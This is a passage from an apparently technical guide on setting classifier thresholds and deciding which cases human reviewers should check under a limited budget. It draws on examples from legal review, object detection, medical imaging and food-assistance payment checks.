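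Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) point out in *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* that different people often work on the two phases. Senior lawyers who bill up to $1,000 an hour may label the training documents, while contract lawyers at perhaps $40 an hour do the remaining review. Their cost model therefore has four prices, one for each type of document (relevant or irrelevant) in each phase.

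They simulated reviews of news articles and of emails to and from a governor of Florida. One phase was cheapest when all four prices were equal, because a label then costs the same in either phase and a training label also improves the model. When training labels cost ten times as much, a two-phase workflow that chose documents the same way was 36 to 47% cheaper on average, depending on the collection. In one example, the best time to stop training moved from the 20th batch of documents to the 9th.

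A fixed extra charge for each relevant document, such as the cost of checking it for attorney-client privilege, did not change the best stopping point, because the target already set how many relevant documents the lawyers had to find. Without such a target, the charge would affect the choice of threshold, since a lower threshold sends more true cases to reviewers, who spend time confirming each one.

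Yang and colleagues assumed the price ratios and let the second phase stop at exactly the right document, which real reviewers can't do. The simulations are good evidence that relative costs can change which workflow is best, but the savings may be smaller in practice.

### Other demands on the same experts

Routine review is rarely the experts' only job. In a literature review of 164 studies, McEwen and colleagues describe how wildlife monitoring programmes divide expert hours between labelling training data, testing the model and verifying detections. They found that researchers almost never counted the cost of the labels used for testing.

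One set of labels usually can't serve all three purposes. Training often uses the cases that are hardest for the model to classify, and McEwen and colleagues warn that thresholds fitted to such cases don't carry over to the full stream of data. Routine delete-only review produces no labels below the current threshold, so it can't show what a lower one would find. Choosing a threshold requires a separate random sample, and the budget should include the time to label it.

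### What to measure in a pilot

CellBoost has a useful design for a pilot. People judge a sample of the machine's suggestions, both confident and unsure, and then search a few complete sections for missed cells. At 108 and 35 minutes, the two tasks took less than two and a half hours per brain. A pilot for choosing a threshold should measure the following:

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
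| Cases per day at each score | Run the machine on ordinary recent data |
| Share of true cases at each score | Label a random sample that includes cases below the current threshold |
| Time to confirm a true case and to reject a false one | Time them separately, near the thresholds under consideration |
| Time to search one image or recording, and missed cases found | Search a few completely |
| Time to mark a missed case | Start timing once the reviewer has found it |
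| People per case | Count second opinions and discussions |
| Later work caused by each positive | Ask whoever receives the final output |
| Reviewers' own error rates | Include some cases with known answers |
| Usable review time per day | Subtract breaks, meetings, training and labelling for other purposes |

Suppose the car detector produces 10,000 candidate boxes a day, with the same mix of scores as before, and one person reviews them in delete-only mode. A seven-hour day has 420 minutes. Hovda and colleagues counted 180 working days a year instead of the standard 226 to allow for professional discussions, training, breaks and sick leave, a reduction of about a fifth. The same reduction here leaves 336 minutes. Labelling a random sample takes 36 of those, so the review budget is 300 minutes.

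Suppose the pilot found that confirming a car takes 10 seconds and rejecting a false box takes 15. Reviewing everything flagged would then take:

| Threshold | Boxes with a car | False boxes | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 700 | 150 | 154 |
| 0.4 | 820 | 390 | 234 |
| 0.2 | 900 | 790 | 348 |

The review budget covers every box at a threshold of 0.4, with 66 minutes to spare, but is 48 minutes short at 0.2. A pilot run only at 0.6 would have given an average of 10.9 seconds per box, which implies about 1,650 reviews a day. At 0.2, a reviewer who starts with the lowest scores completes only about 1,420 a day, because more of the boxes are false and false boxes take longer to review.

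About 25 false boxes would remain at the end of the day. Removing them would take 48 more minutes of review than the budget allows, or about two minutes per box. The team can compare this with other uses of the same 48 minutes, such as labelling a larger random sample.

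## Computing the thresholds for a given budget

A pilot supplies a labelled sample, the classifier's score for each case, and the time each kind of review takes. These are enough to find the joint threshold by trying every threshold on the sample and calculating what the reviewers would have had time to review.

### Trying every threshold

1. Run the classifier on a labelled validation set, a random sample of ordinary cases that played no part in training.
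2. Scale the review budget to the sample. If the sample is a tenth of a day's cases, use a tenth of the day's review time.
3. Pick a threshold and flag every case at or above it.
4. List the cases that reviewers would see, in the order in which they would see them.
5. Go down the list, correcting each wrong label and subtracting the time each review takes, until the time runs out.
6. Count TP, FP and FN in the final output and calculate the measure of success.
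7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for every other threshold and keep the best one.
8. Repeat the search for each budget under consideration.

Only the scores that occur in the sample need to be tried as thresholds, since moving a threshold between two neighbouring scores does not change the result. Step 8 needs only a single pass down the list, with the result recorded after each review, because that pass also covers every smaller budget. Plotting the best result at each budget against review time gives the accuracy-budget curve.

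For band review, step 3 sets the lower limit of the band. Reviewers work upwards from there, and the upper limit is the point they reach when their time runs out.

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used this kind of simulation to compare ways of checking American food-assistance payments before they go out. In one, a statistical model ranks households by their risk of an error, and reviewers check chosen parts of each file, such as earned income. Each check takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of finding and correcting any error there. In another, an AI system flags specific discrepancies. Each flag takes 5 minutes to check, and the reviewer corrects a real error 80% of the time. Chohlas-Wood increased staff time from zero to enough for every check and recorded the errors left at each level. Using the risk model alone cost about seven times as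 much as combining it with the flags. The flags were also simulated, assuming the AI would catch 80% of the errors visible in the paperwork, so the ratio depends on a system that nobody has yet tested on this task.

The search works with uncalibrated scores, any measure, unequal review times and reviewers who make mistakes, but it can't correct for a classifier that ranks cases in the wrong order. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) describes an artificial dataset on which the highest possible F1 was 67.5%. Before the thresholds were adjusted, the best trained classifier reached 58.0%. Searching for a threshold raised two types of classifier to the maximum, but a third, logistic regression, reached only 56.5% because no cut-off on its scores could separate the cases properly.

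Sometimes no threshold is good enough. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers software that reads financial documents, with limits on both the errors and the share of documents people can review. If no threshold meets all the limits, the paper's rule is that the software should not process documents on its own, and that nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. (Even a threshold that does meet them needs a further check on cases held out from the search.)

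### What one review is worth

The search finds a threshold but doesn't show why it falls where it does. We can see why by looking at the value of reviewing a single case.

If the score *p* is calibrated, the reviewer is always right, and accuracy is the measure, the value of a review is the probability that the machine's decision is wrong. That probability is 1 − *p* if the machine flags the case and *p* if it does not. With a threshold of 0.5, the machine always picks the more likely label, so the value of a review is min(*p*, 1 − *p*). This is 0.5 for a case scored 0.5 and 0.1 for a case scored 0.1 or 0.9.

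A fixed number of reviews should therefore go to the cases with scores nearest 0.5. The band of reviewed scores extends equally far on both sides of 0.5, for example from 0.3 to 0.7, whatever the distribution of the scores. The distribution determines only how wide a band the budget will cover.

When the two kinds of error have different costs, the value of reviewing a case is the smaller of *p* × (cost of a miss) and (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the machine should flag every case scored above 1/6, and reviews are most valuable at that score. Reviewing an unflagged case scored 0.1 is then worth as much as reviewing a flagged case scored 0.5.

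Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, give a computer-checked proof of the general rule behind these formulas. The value of consulting a person equals the loss you would expect from sticking to the machine's decision after hearing the person's answer. If no possible answer would change the decision, the consultation has no value, however much the person knows.

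That makes min(*p*, 1 − *p*) an upper limit, because a real reviewer, unlike an infallible one, often can't overturn a label. Shah and colleagues combined a chest X-ray model with five radiologists' readings for five conditions, giving 25 reader-condition pairs. When false alarms and misses were equally bad, the threshold was 1/2, and in every pair some readings changed the best decision. With the same readings but a false alarm five times as bad as a miss, the threshold was 5/6, and in 18 of the pairs no reading changed the decision.

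*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds the reviewers' mistakes and the cost of their time to the calculation. Suppose an uncorrected error costs *L*, a review costs *c*, and a share *r* of documents is still wrong after review. If the machine's reading has a probability *p* of being wrong, accepting it has an expected cost of *pL*, and reviewing it has an expected cost of *rL* + *c*. Review is cheaper only when *p* is above *r* + *c*/*L*. For example, if *r* is 2% and a review costs a fiftieth as much as an error, *p* must be above 4%.

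### The value of a review when F1 is the measure

F1 takes slightly more work because each error doesn't change it by a fixed amount. The F1 of the whole pipeline is *F* = 2TP / *S*, where *S* is the number of cases flagged in the final output plus the number of positive cases in the data.

Removing a false alarm leaves 2TP as it was and lowers *S* by 1, which raises F1 by about *F*/*S*. Adding a missed case raises 2TP by 2 and *S* by 1, which raises F1 by about (2 − *F*)/*S*. Each correction happens only if the machine was wrong, so on average

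value of reviewing a flagged case ≈ *F*(1 − *p*) / *S*

value of reviewing an unflagged case ≈ (2 − *F*)*p* / *S*.

*Utility-Theoretic Ranking for Semi-Automated Text Classification* (Berardi, Esuli and Sebastiani, 2015) calculates these gains for a set of 100 documents with 10 true positives, 30 false alarms and 20 misses. F1 is 20/70, or 0.286. Correcting the first miss raises it by 0.0241, while removing a false alarm instead raises it by 0.0041, about a sixth as much. The paper also proves that correcting a miss always helps F1 more than removing a false alarm if at least two errors remain. The difference shrinks as the output improves, because 2 − *F* and *F* both approach 1.

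The two values are equal when *F*(1 − *p*) = (2 − *F*)*p*, which simplifies to *p* = *F*/2. This is the half-of-F1 rule for a classifier without human review, except that *F* is now the F1 after review. Cases at *p* = *F*/2 are the most valuable to review, and the value decreases as *p* moves away from *F*/2 in either direction.

Reviewing every case whose value is at least some cut-off gives a band of scores to review. Multiplying both values by *S* keeps the numbers readable. Suppose the pipeline's F1 is 0.9 and the cut-off on value times *S* is 0.18. A flagged case is worth reviewing if 0.9(1 − *p*) is at least 0.18, which means *p* is at most 0.80. An unflagged case is worth reviewing if 1.1*p* is at least 0.18, which means *p* is at least about 0.164. People decide the cases scored between about 0.16 and 0.80, and the classifier decides the rest.

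The right cut-off is the one at which the band holds as many cases as the budget allows. If there are too many, raise it. For an F1 of 0.9, the bands are:

| Cut-off on value × *S* | Lower limit | Upper limit | Accuracy band with the same upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 |

The F1 bands extend to slightly lower scores than the accuracy bands because, under F1, finding a missed case is worth more than removing a false alarm. At an F1 of 0.9, the difference is small. At an F1 of 0.5, finding a missed case is worth three times as much as removing a false alarm, and reviews are most valuable at a score of 0.25.

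Berardi and colleagues tested how much this matters for the order of review, using news stories with 115 possible topics and a simulated reviewer who made no mistakes. They measured how much further error fell than it would with a random order, for a reviewer who checks a tenth of the stories on average. Reviewing the least confident labels first scored 0.108 with one type of classifier and 0.352 with another, while starting with the documents whose review should raise F1 the most scored 0.226 and 0.531. On a much larger medical collection, the improvement was only about 10%.

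Some of the improvement on the news stories probably comes from rare topics rather than from the difference between misses and false alarms. Berardi and colleagues averaged F1 over the topics, and a rare topic has a small *S*, so one correction there changes the average much more than one in a common topic. The error reduction probably won't double for someone detecting a single class.

### Recomputing *F* until it settles

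These formulas are circular because the band depends on the pipeline's F1, which nobody can know before choosing the band. *Online Classification with Complex Metrics* (2016) notes the same difficulty for many measures of this kind, even without reviewers, because the best threshold depends on the best classifier, so no one can calculate it directly.

Dinkelbach's method, a standard technique for maximising a ratio, solves this by guessing *F*, finding the best band for that guess, calculating the F1 it gives, and using the result as the next guess. For a given *F*, it chooses the labels and reviews that maximise 2TP − *F* × *S*, a sum to which each case contributes separately. Flagging a case without review contributes 2*p* − *F* on average, which is positive when *p* is above *F*/2. Reviewing it contributes (2 − *F*)*p* on average, because the reviewer flags it only if it is truly positive.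 The gain from review is the reviewed contribution minus the machine's own, which is *F*(1 − *p*) for a flagged case and (2 − *F*)*p* for an unflagged one, as before.

In the earlier example, a low threshold was no longer worthwhile once human review was added. Of 100 true cases, 50 are among 100 cases scored 0.5, and 40 are among 150 cases scored about 0.27. The other 10 are spread too thinly to be worth looking for. Reviewers can check 100 cases, which can now include unflagged ones.

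The machine's own F1 is 0.514, so the first guess for the threshold is half of that, 0.257, and the machine flags both groups. The value of a review, multiplied by *S*, is 0.514 × 0.5 = 0.257 in the upper group and 0.514 × 0.733 = 0.377 in the lower one. All 100 reviews therefore go to the lower group, its other 50 cases stay flagged, and F1 is 0.651.

The threshold is now half of 0.651, or 0.325. The lower group falls below it, so the machine should leave out that group's 50 unreviewed cases. The values become 0.325 for the upper group and 1.349 × 0.267 = 0.360 for the lower, so people still review the same 100 cases. Leaving out the other 50 raises F1 to 0.676. Another round starting from 0.676 changes no decisions, so the calculation has converged.

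The method typically takes three rounds. *Accelerated Dinkelbach method* (2025) describes its convergence as superlinear, meaning that the remaining error shrinks by a larger factor in each round. On a spreadsheet of scores, each round takes one sort and a few sums.

The values don't need to be updated while people work. Berardi and colleagues compared a ranking fixed at the start with one recalculated after every correction, and in 7 of 10 comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. On the largest collection, the recalculated ranking took about 50 times as long to compute. One correction barely changes F1 when there are thousands of cases. In the example above, too, recalculating never changed which group people reviewed. It did change the labels the machine gave to unreviewed cases, whereas Berardi and colleagues kept those labels fixed.

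### When reviews take different times

Ranking cases by value per second of review time can reverse the order that the F1 formulas give. Suppose F1 is 0.9, confirming a positive takes 10 seconds, and rejecting a false one takes 15. Reviewing a flagged case scored 0.8 is worth 0.18/*S* and takes 11 seconds on average. Reviewing an unflagged case scored 0.2 is worth 0.22/*S* and takes 14 seconds on average. The case scored 0.8 is worth slightly more per second (0.0164/*S* against 0.0157/*S*), although it is worth less per review.

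The food-assistance simulation has a much larger gap. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of the AI's flags pointed to real errors and that reviewers corrected 80% of those. An hour covers 12 flags and corrects about 7.7 errors. An hour of ordinary checks covers six parts of files at a success rate of 50%, so it would correct only 3 errors even if every part contained one. On these assumptions, reviewers should finish the flags before they check anything else, however risky the other households look. Chohlas-Wood also simulated working strictly in order of risk, with flag checks and ordinary checks mixed together, and this generally left more payment errors for the same staff time. (The calculation here counts errors, while the official error rate counts dollars, so a few large errors could still change the order.)

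When cases take different amounts of time to review, the ones worth reviewing may not form a single range of scores. A quick check of a fairly clear case can be a better use of time than a long investigation of a doubtful one. If the review tool accepts only a lower and an upper score limit, the search at the start of this section can find the best pair, using the actual review times.

### When the machine-only threshold is still right

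In band review with accuracy as the measure, the machine-only threshold of 0.5 is in the middle of the band. People decide every case near it, so moving it to 0.4 or 0.6 doesn't change the final output if both values are inside the band. Franc and colleagues proved this in general for errors with fixed costs. When a machine hands over a given share of cases, the best labels for the rest are the ones it would have given on its own, and its labels for the cases it hands over don't matter. A team in this position can therefore choose the threshold first and add reviewers later.

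In delete-only review, the detection threshold is also the lower limit of the review band. Sending people every case scored from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore requires a threshold of 0.2. A larger budget widens the band, so the threshold generally falls, as Veit and colleagues found with their car detector. A threshold of 0.5 would cut off the lower half of the band, and the reviews meant for those cases would go to cases above 0.8, which are nearly all correct.

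With F1, band review raises the best threshold. The machine-only threshold is half of the machine's F1, while the band surrounds half of the pipeline's F1, which is higher. Usually the band includes both thresholds, so either one works. In the example with 250 doubtful cases, however, the machine-only threshold was 0.257, the best one after review was 0.338, and 50 unreviewed cases lay between them. Keeping the machine-only threshold would have given an F1 of 0.651 instead of 0.676. Keeping it is riskiest when many scores lie close to the threshold and the budget covers only some of them.

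A quick test of a delete-only threshold already in use is to compare *F*(1 − *p*) for the last case that reviewers reach before time runs out with (2 − *F*)*p* for the highest-scoring case below the threshold. If the second number is larger, the threshold is too high.

In the cat album, with the threshold at 0.382 and time for 120 reviews, F1 is 0.913. The family's last checks are on photos scored 0.9 and are worth 0.913 × 0.1 = 0.091 each, while checking a photo scored 0.1 is worth 1.087 × 0.1 = 0.109. By this test the threshold should be lower, but lowering it to 0.1 made the album worse, because the software gives 80 photos that same score and the threshold has to admit all of them. If their scores differed slightly, the family could admit 60 of them, skip the 60 highest-scored photos and reach an F1 of 0.918. When scores are coarse, the machine-only threshold can therefore be the best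 one available even if the formula gives a slightly lower one.

### Simulating two thresholds

Goran Murić and Steven Minton simulated band review in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. Each run had 10,000 cases with calibrated scores and a perfect reviewer. To imitate a classifier that is usually confident, they drew half the scores from a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.88 and half from one with a mean of 0.12.

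They tried 30 lower limits between 0.01 and 0.50 with 30 upper limits between 0.50 and 0.99, and repeated the simulation 100 times for each of the 900 pairs. Then they plotted F1 against the share of cases sent to people and kept the pairs that no other pair beat. With 20% of cases reviewed, the best F1 was about 0.93.

The same scores give an F1 of 0.88 with no review, and reviewing a random 20% would raise that to about 0.91. The value formulas give limits of about 0.16 and 0.81 for this budget and an F1 of 0.93, which agrees with the simulation. A band centred on 0.5, from 0.18 to 0.82, also gives 0.93. For a classifier this confident, choosing the band for accuracy barely lowers F1.

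Murić and Minton also tried uneven mixtures. Reaching a high F1 required little review when 70% of the scores came from the upper curve and much more when 70% came from the lower curve. The two mixtures are mirror images, and with no review both classifiers are right 88% of the time, although Murić and Minton describe the second as less confident. Their F1 scores differ (0.91 and 0.82) because F1 ignores true negatives, and the second classifier has more of those. A team that uses such F1 results to set a review budget should check that its share of positive cases is similar.

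The grid is limited to bands that include 0.5. If the pipeline's F1 is 0.6, reviews are most valuable at a score of 0.3, and with a small budget the best band may lie entirely below 0.5. A search for the best F1 should therefore allow both limits of the band to fall below 0.5.

Murić and Minton chose scores that cluster near 0 and 1 because their own system for entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, produces scores like that. Their F1 figures come only from simulated scores, and the simulation treats each score as an exact probability. A team could make the same calculation with its own classifier's scores, even without true labels. This is a reasonable way to plan a budget, but the result is a forecast that depends on the accuracy of the scores. If only 90% of cases scored 0.99 were positive, the calculated F1 would not change, but the real F1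 would be lower.

The model's formal objective has a more basic flaw. Murić and Minton propose to maximise the expected number of true positives within the review budget. This total includes positive cases that score above the upper limit, which the machine accepts, and those inside the band, which the reviewer accepts. It therefore counts every positive case above the lower limit, regardless of where the upper limit is set.

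The best strategy under this objective is then to set both limits close to zero. The machine flags everything, no items fall between the limits for human review, and the number of true positives is at its maximum. The cat album would contain all 1,000 photos, 100 with cats and 900 without. The simulations never reached this point because the grid kept the upper limit at 0.50 or more, so lowering the lower limit always used more of the review budget.

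The F1 curves don't have this problem, since Murić and Minton calculated F1 separately for each pair of limits and false positives lower it. In a footnote, they suggest other objectives, such as the total number of correct decisions or a weighted sum of all four outcomes. Any of these works if it penalizes false positives. For example, if each stray cancels out one cat, flagging the 80 photos scored 0.1 without reviewing them adds 8 cats and 72 strays, a net loss of 64. If the family reviews them first, the same photos add 8 cats and no strays.

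## Sending people the cases where they add most

If reviewers never made mistakes, the most useful case to review would be the one the classifier is most likely to get wrong. But reviewers do make mistakes, often on the same cases as the classifier. A dark, blurred photo is hard for both, so reviewing it may only replace one guess with another.

The score can also hide errors that a person would catch at once. A calibrated score is right for all the cases that receive it as a group, but it can be wrong for a particular kind of case within that group. Of the 60 photos in the cat library scored 0.9, six show no cat. Suppose those six show cat-shaped cushions, and four of the other 54 show real cats curled up in the same way. The software is then wrong on six of the ten photos of this kind, even though 0.9 is the right score for the 60 photos as a whole.

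Suppose people can decide two of the following four photos, and the software decides the other two with a threshold of 0.5.

| Photo | Score | Chance the software is wrong | Chance a person is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark shape on a sofa | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Distant animal in a field | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Tail behind a curtain | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Curled-up cat or cushion | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

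With no review, the expected number of errors is 1.80. The software is least certain about the first two photos, but sending those to people lowers the total only to 1.70. Sending the two with the largest difference instead lowers it to 0.94. If people decided all four, the total would be 0.84, so reviewing those two gives most of the reduction that reviewing all four would.

### Predicting both kinds of error

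Ranking cases by the difference requires estimating how often the machine and the reviewers go wrong on each kind of case. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, did this for photographs of the retina. Doctors use these photographs to look for diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the retina, and to decide which patients need a specialist. The study scored each photograph with a neural network and set the threshold so that the network referred as many patients as the doctors did.

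Several doctors had independently graded each test photograph, and a group had then discussed it and agreed on a final grade. Treating the final grade as correct gave the doctors' error rate on each photograph. The network was right more often overall, but the doctors did better on about 5% of the photographs.

Raghu and colleagues trained two more networks, one to predict where doctors would disagree with each other and one to predict where the first network would be wrong. They ranked the photographs by the difference between the two predictions, left some to the machine and gave the rest to doctors. The total number of doctors' readings stayed the same, so if the machine handled half the photographs, each of the others got two readings instead of one.

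Doctors alone were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the network alone about 4%. The best division of the work between them had an error rate of roughly 3.5%, about an eighth lower than the network's. Part of that gain comes from the second opinions rather than from a better choice of cases, and the overall figures don't separate the two.

Raghu and colleagues also tried ranking by the network's uncertainty alone, measured as *m*(1 − *m*) for a score *m*, which is largest at 0.5. This too did better than either doctors or the network alone, but the gain was smaller. Counting from the safest photograph until the network's first error, the uncertainty ranking covered 35% of the photographs and the two predictors covered 44%. (Since the count stops just before a known error, a new batch of the same size could contain a few.)

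The comparison may slightly understate how well plain uncertainty works. The network's scores were poorly calibrated, and its threshold was not necessarily at 0.5, so the scores nearest 0.5 may not have marked its most doubtful decisions. Recalibrating the scores might have closed some of the gap. But ranking by the true error rates did much better than either method, so better predictions of error could still help a good deal.

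### The best rule when people can take only some cases

Research on "learning to defer" studies machines that decide some cases and hand the rest to a person. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved what the best rule is for any given machine when people can take at most a fixed share of cases. A case should go to a person if the machine's expected loss on it, minus the person's expected loss, is above a cut-off. (The loss can be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, or any other cost.)

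The cut-off is set to use up the allowed share, but never below zero. If people do better than the machine on only 10% of cases, half of a 20% budget should go unused, because the extra reviews would add errors. For the four photos, the last two go to people at any cut-off between 0.05 and 0.28.

If reviewers are perfect, their loss is zero and the rule ranks cases by the machine's chance of error, as in the previous section. If reviewers are wrong equally often on every case, say 5% of the time, subtracting 0.05 from every case leaves the order unchanged, but review should stop once the machine's chance of error falls to 5%. Reviewer error therefore changes the order only when it varies from case to case.

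The rule needs a loss that can be summed over cases, and F1 can't be computed that way. The previous section's weights for the pipeline's F1 (2 − *F* for a miss and *F* for a false alarm) provide such a loss.

### Retraining the machine for its share of the work

A team that can retrain its classifier can also train it for the cases it will still decide. Okati and colleagues also proved that the classifier that works best alone is generally not the best one to combine with people. When training has found the best stand-alone classifier, no small change to its settings lowers the total loss, because whatever a change gains on some cases it loses on others. If those gains and losses don't also cancel within the group of cases that people will decide, they don't cancel among the remaining cases either, so some small change will improve the classifier on the cases it still has to decide.

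Retraining helps when a model is too simple to fit every case well and has to do worse on some to do better on others. This is consistent with the result from Franc and colleagues that the machine's best labels for the remaining cases don't change when people take over the others, because their result is for a classifier that can give each case its best label separately.

Okati and colleagues illustrate this with 72 points from a curve that alternates between two S-shapes, and a model that can fit only one. Simulated people, who were more accurate on some parts of the curve than others, could predict any of the points instead of the model.

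| Model | Who decides which points | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to work alone | Model decides all | 0.0053 |
| Trained to work alone | Best division for this model | 0.0020 |
| Retrained for its share | Best division for this model | 0.0009 |
| Retrained for its share | Division made for the old model | 0.0031 |

The last row shows the risk of updating a classifier but keeping the old review rule. Retraining gave up accuracy on the points meant for human review, and the old rule left the model to decide some of them.

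Okati and colleagues tested their method on real data, classifying 24,783 tweets for hate speech and 10,000 images of galaxies by shape. The method alternates between retraining the model and dividing the cases again between the model and people. On both datasets, its lowest error rate was below any that four alternatives achieved, whatever the limit on the share of cases sent to people. It reached that rate with a limit of 80% for the tweets and 60% for the galaxies. These tests probably overstate how much human review adds, because the true label in both datasets was the one most human labellers had chosen, so people counted as wrong only when they disagreed with the majority.

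Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, got less encouraging results. In their model, a person sees the machine's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or solves the case alone. A correct decision scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and solving the case subtracts 0.5 for effort. A person who is always right therefore scores 0.5 by solving a case, and accepting has a higher expected score only when the machine's confidence is above 0.75. Below that, the person solves the case alone and the machine's accuracy makes no difference, so Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected score instead of the classifier's accuracy.

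With a simple linear classifier, the expected score on data about deaths in hospital rose from 0.694 to 0.760. On three other real datasets, covering credit and reoffending, the gains were between 0 and 0.015. With a small neural network, the score rose by up to 0.049 but fell by 0.027 on one dataset.

Even these gains are doubtful, because the expected score depends on the machine's confidence in the right answer and so rises when that confidence increases on cases it already got right. Bansal and colleagues also calculated the score from the decisions themselves, and by that measure the new training made the team worse on all four real datasets, with both kinds of classifier. The hospital score fell from 0.800 to 0.765. On one of the credit datasets, the retrained linear classifier had such low confidence on every case that the person had to solve them all. The team then scored 0.5 per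 case, down from 0.575 with the ordinary classifier.

No real people took part, so these results are about training methods, not how people use advice. Okati and colleagues proved that there is usually a classifier that would work better with the reviewers, but training may not find it. Most teams should first change which cases people see, since that leaves the classifier as it is and is easy to undo.

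### Two kinds of reviewer

Even with perfect reviewers, uncertainty can be a poor guide to which cases to review if the seriousness of an error depends on a second question. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's request, except privileged ones, such as confidential legal advice, which go on a list called a privilege log. Irrelevant documents are withheld without being listed.

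*Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege* (Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur, 2018) describes a system for this work called MINECORE. One classifier estimates the chance that a document is relevant, and another estimates the chance that it is privileged. MINECORE then chooses whether to hand over, log or withhold each document, based on which option has the lowest expected cost. A person checks the document only if the check is expected to reduce the cost of errors by more than the reviewer's wages. Junior lawyers check relevance first, then more expensive senior lawyers check privilege.

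Oard and colleagues asked three experts for realistic prices. The first put a junior check at $1 and a senior check at $5. Handing over a privileged document would cost $600, and logging one that should have been handed over would cost $150. If a document is certainly relevant and has a 30% chance of being privileged, the expected cost is 0.3 × 600 = $180 for handing it over and 0.7 × 150 = $105 for logging it. MINECORE therefore logs it, although it is probably not privileged.

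A senior check would remove that $105 risk for $5. At these prices, a senior check of a relevant document is worthwhile whenever the chance of privilege is between about 0.8% and 96.7%. This is a review band like the earlier ones, but prices set its limits instead of a budget. Checks are most valuable at a 20% chance of privilege, where handing over and logging are equally risky, rather than at 50%.

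A junior check is harder to value because it settles only relevance, not privilege. In another example, with smaller, invented prices, a document has a 22% chance of being relevant and, if it is, a 45% chance of being privileged. Withholding it has an expected cost of 1.65. If the junior lawyer finds it irrelevant, the cost drops to zero. If it is relevant, the cheapest option is to hand it over, which still has an expected cost of 2.25 because it may be privileged. The average cost after the check is 0.22 × 2.25, or about 0.50, so the check saves about 1.15. This is more than the check's price of 1, so it goes ahead. If the document turns out to be relevant, a senior check costs 2 and saves 2.25, so that goes ahead too.

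Oard and colleagues found no public collection of documents labelled for both relevance and privilege, so they simulated the process on 199,328 news stories. In each of 120 runs, one news topic stood in for relevance and another for privilege. With the first expert's prices, the median total cost was about $73,000, and people checked at most 9.5% of the documents for relevance and 4% for privilege. Full automation typically cost 29% more, and having people check everything cost 235% more.

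Checking the same number of documents as MINECORE, but choosing those with probabilities nearest 0.5, cost 47% more. That figure exaggerates the benefit of choosing the right documents to check, because this method also didn't use error prices when labelling the documents nobody checked. That probably explains why it cost more than full automation with no checks. Comparing MINECORE with full automation is more useful, because both use error prices when labelling.

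The benefit also depended heavily on the prices. With the second expert's prices, full automation cost only 2% more than MINECORE. With the third expert's, most errors cost $1 or less and no document was worth checking. The simulation assumed perfect reviewers, so with real lawyers, the expected cost of their mistakes would have to be subtracted from the saving from each check.

### When each reviewer has a set share of the work

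Many teams have several reviewers with different skills and limited hours. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) extends the rule to any number of people and machines, each of which must take a set share of the cases. Each person or machine has a penalty, which is higher when more cases would benefit from that person or machine than its share allows. Each case goes to the one with the highest expected accuracy minus its penalty.

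Suppose the penalty for using a specialist is 0.12, for a general doctor 0.04 and for the machine zero. On a routine scan, their chances of being right are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Subtracting the penalties leaves 0.83, 0.86 and 0.85, so the general doctor gets the scan. On an unusual scan, the chances are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.70, so the specialist gets it. The specialist is equally accurate on both scans but adds much more on the second because the general doctor and the machine are less accurate there.

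With one person and one machine, this again gives a cut-off on the difference in their accuracy. But Wu and colleagues fix each share exactly, while Okati and colleagues set only a maximum. Even if the machine is more accurate on every case, people still get their share, which consists of the cases where the machine's lead is smallest.

Their system learns what each person or machine is good at as the work proceeds. After each case, it checks whether whoever handled the case was right and updates its estimate for that person or machine only. It also keeps a running count of how far each one is above its share of cases, and uses that count to adjust the penalty for sending it more. Nobody has to label the same cases as the machine beforehand, but the true answer has to become known soon after each decision, and in much review work it never does.

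In one test, a human annotator and a neural network shared the work of classifying noisy pictures. Assigning pictures by estimated skill led to fewer errors than assigning them at random, at every split of the work tested. Another test, on medical images, used two classifiers trained at different hospitals and no people. With the work split equally, the error rate was about 23%, compared with 16% for a rule fitted with hindsight and without capacity limits. Wu and colleagues show that skill can be estimated while cases are being assigned, though this leads to some early mistakes. But random assignment is a weak baseline, and sending people the machine's least confident cases would have been a stronger one.

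### Reviewing part of a case

Sometimes a reviewer needs to judge only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, study what they call human dispatching, where an AI model assesses every aspect of a case and people reassess only some of them. They tested it on about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A language model rated each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence, and a statistical model used these ratings to predict the average score from human reviewers.

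Predictions based on the AI ratings alone were off by about 0.7 points on average. Adding the human rating for one well-chosen aspect reduced the average error to below 0.55. With the two better language models, two or three human ratings were enough to match a prediction based on all ten.

Asking people worked best for aspects where their ratings contained information that the AI ratings lacked and that affected the final score. Asking about the aspects where people and the AI disagreed most did worse, since they can disagree widely about something that hardly affects the score. Choosing aspects separately for each paper also did worse than using the same few for every paper. Tan and colleagues attribute this to limited data, which made the more detailed rule unreliable.

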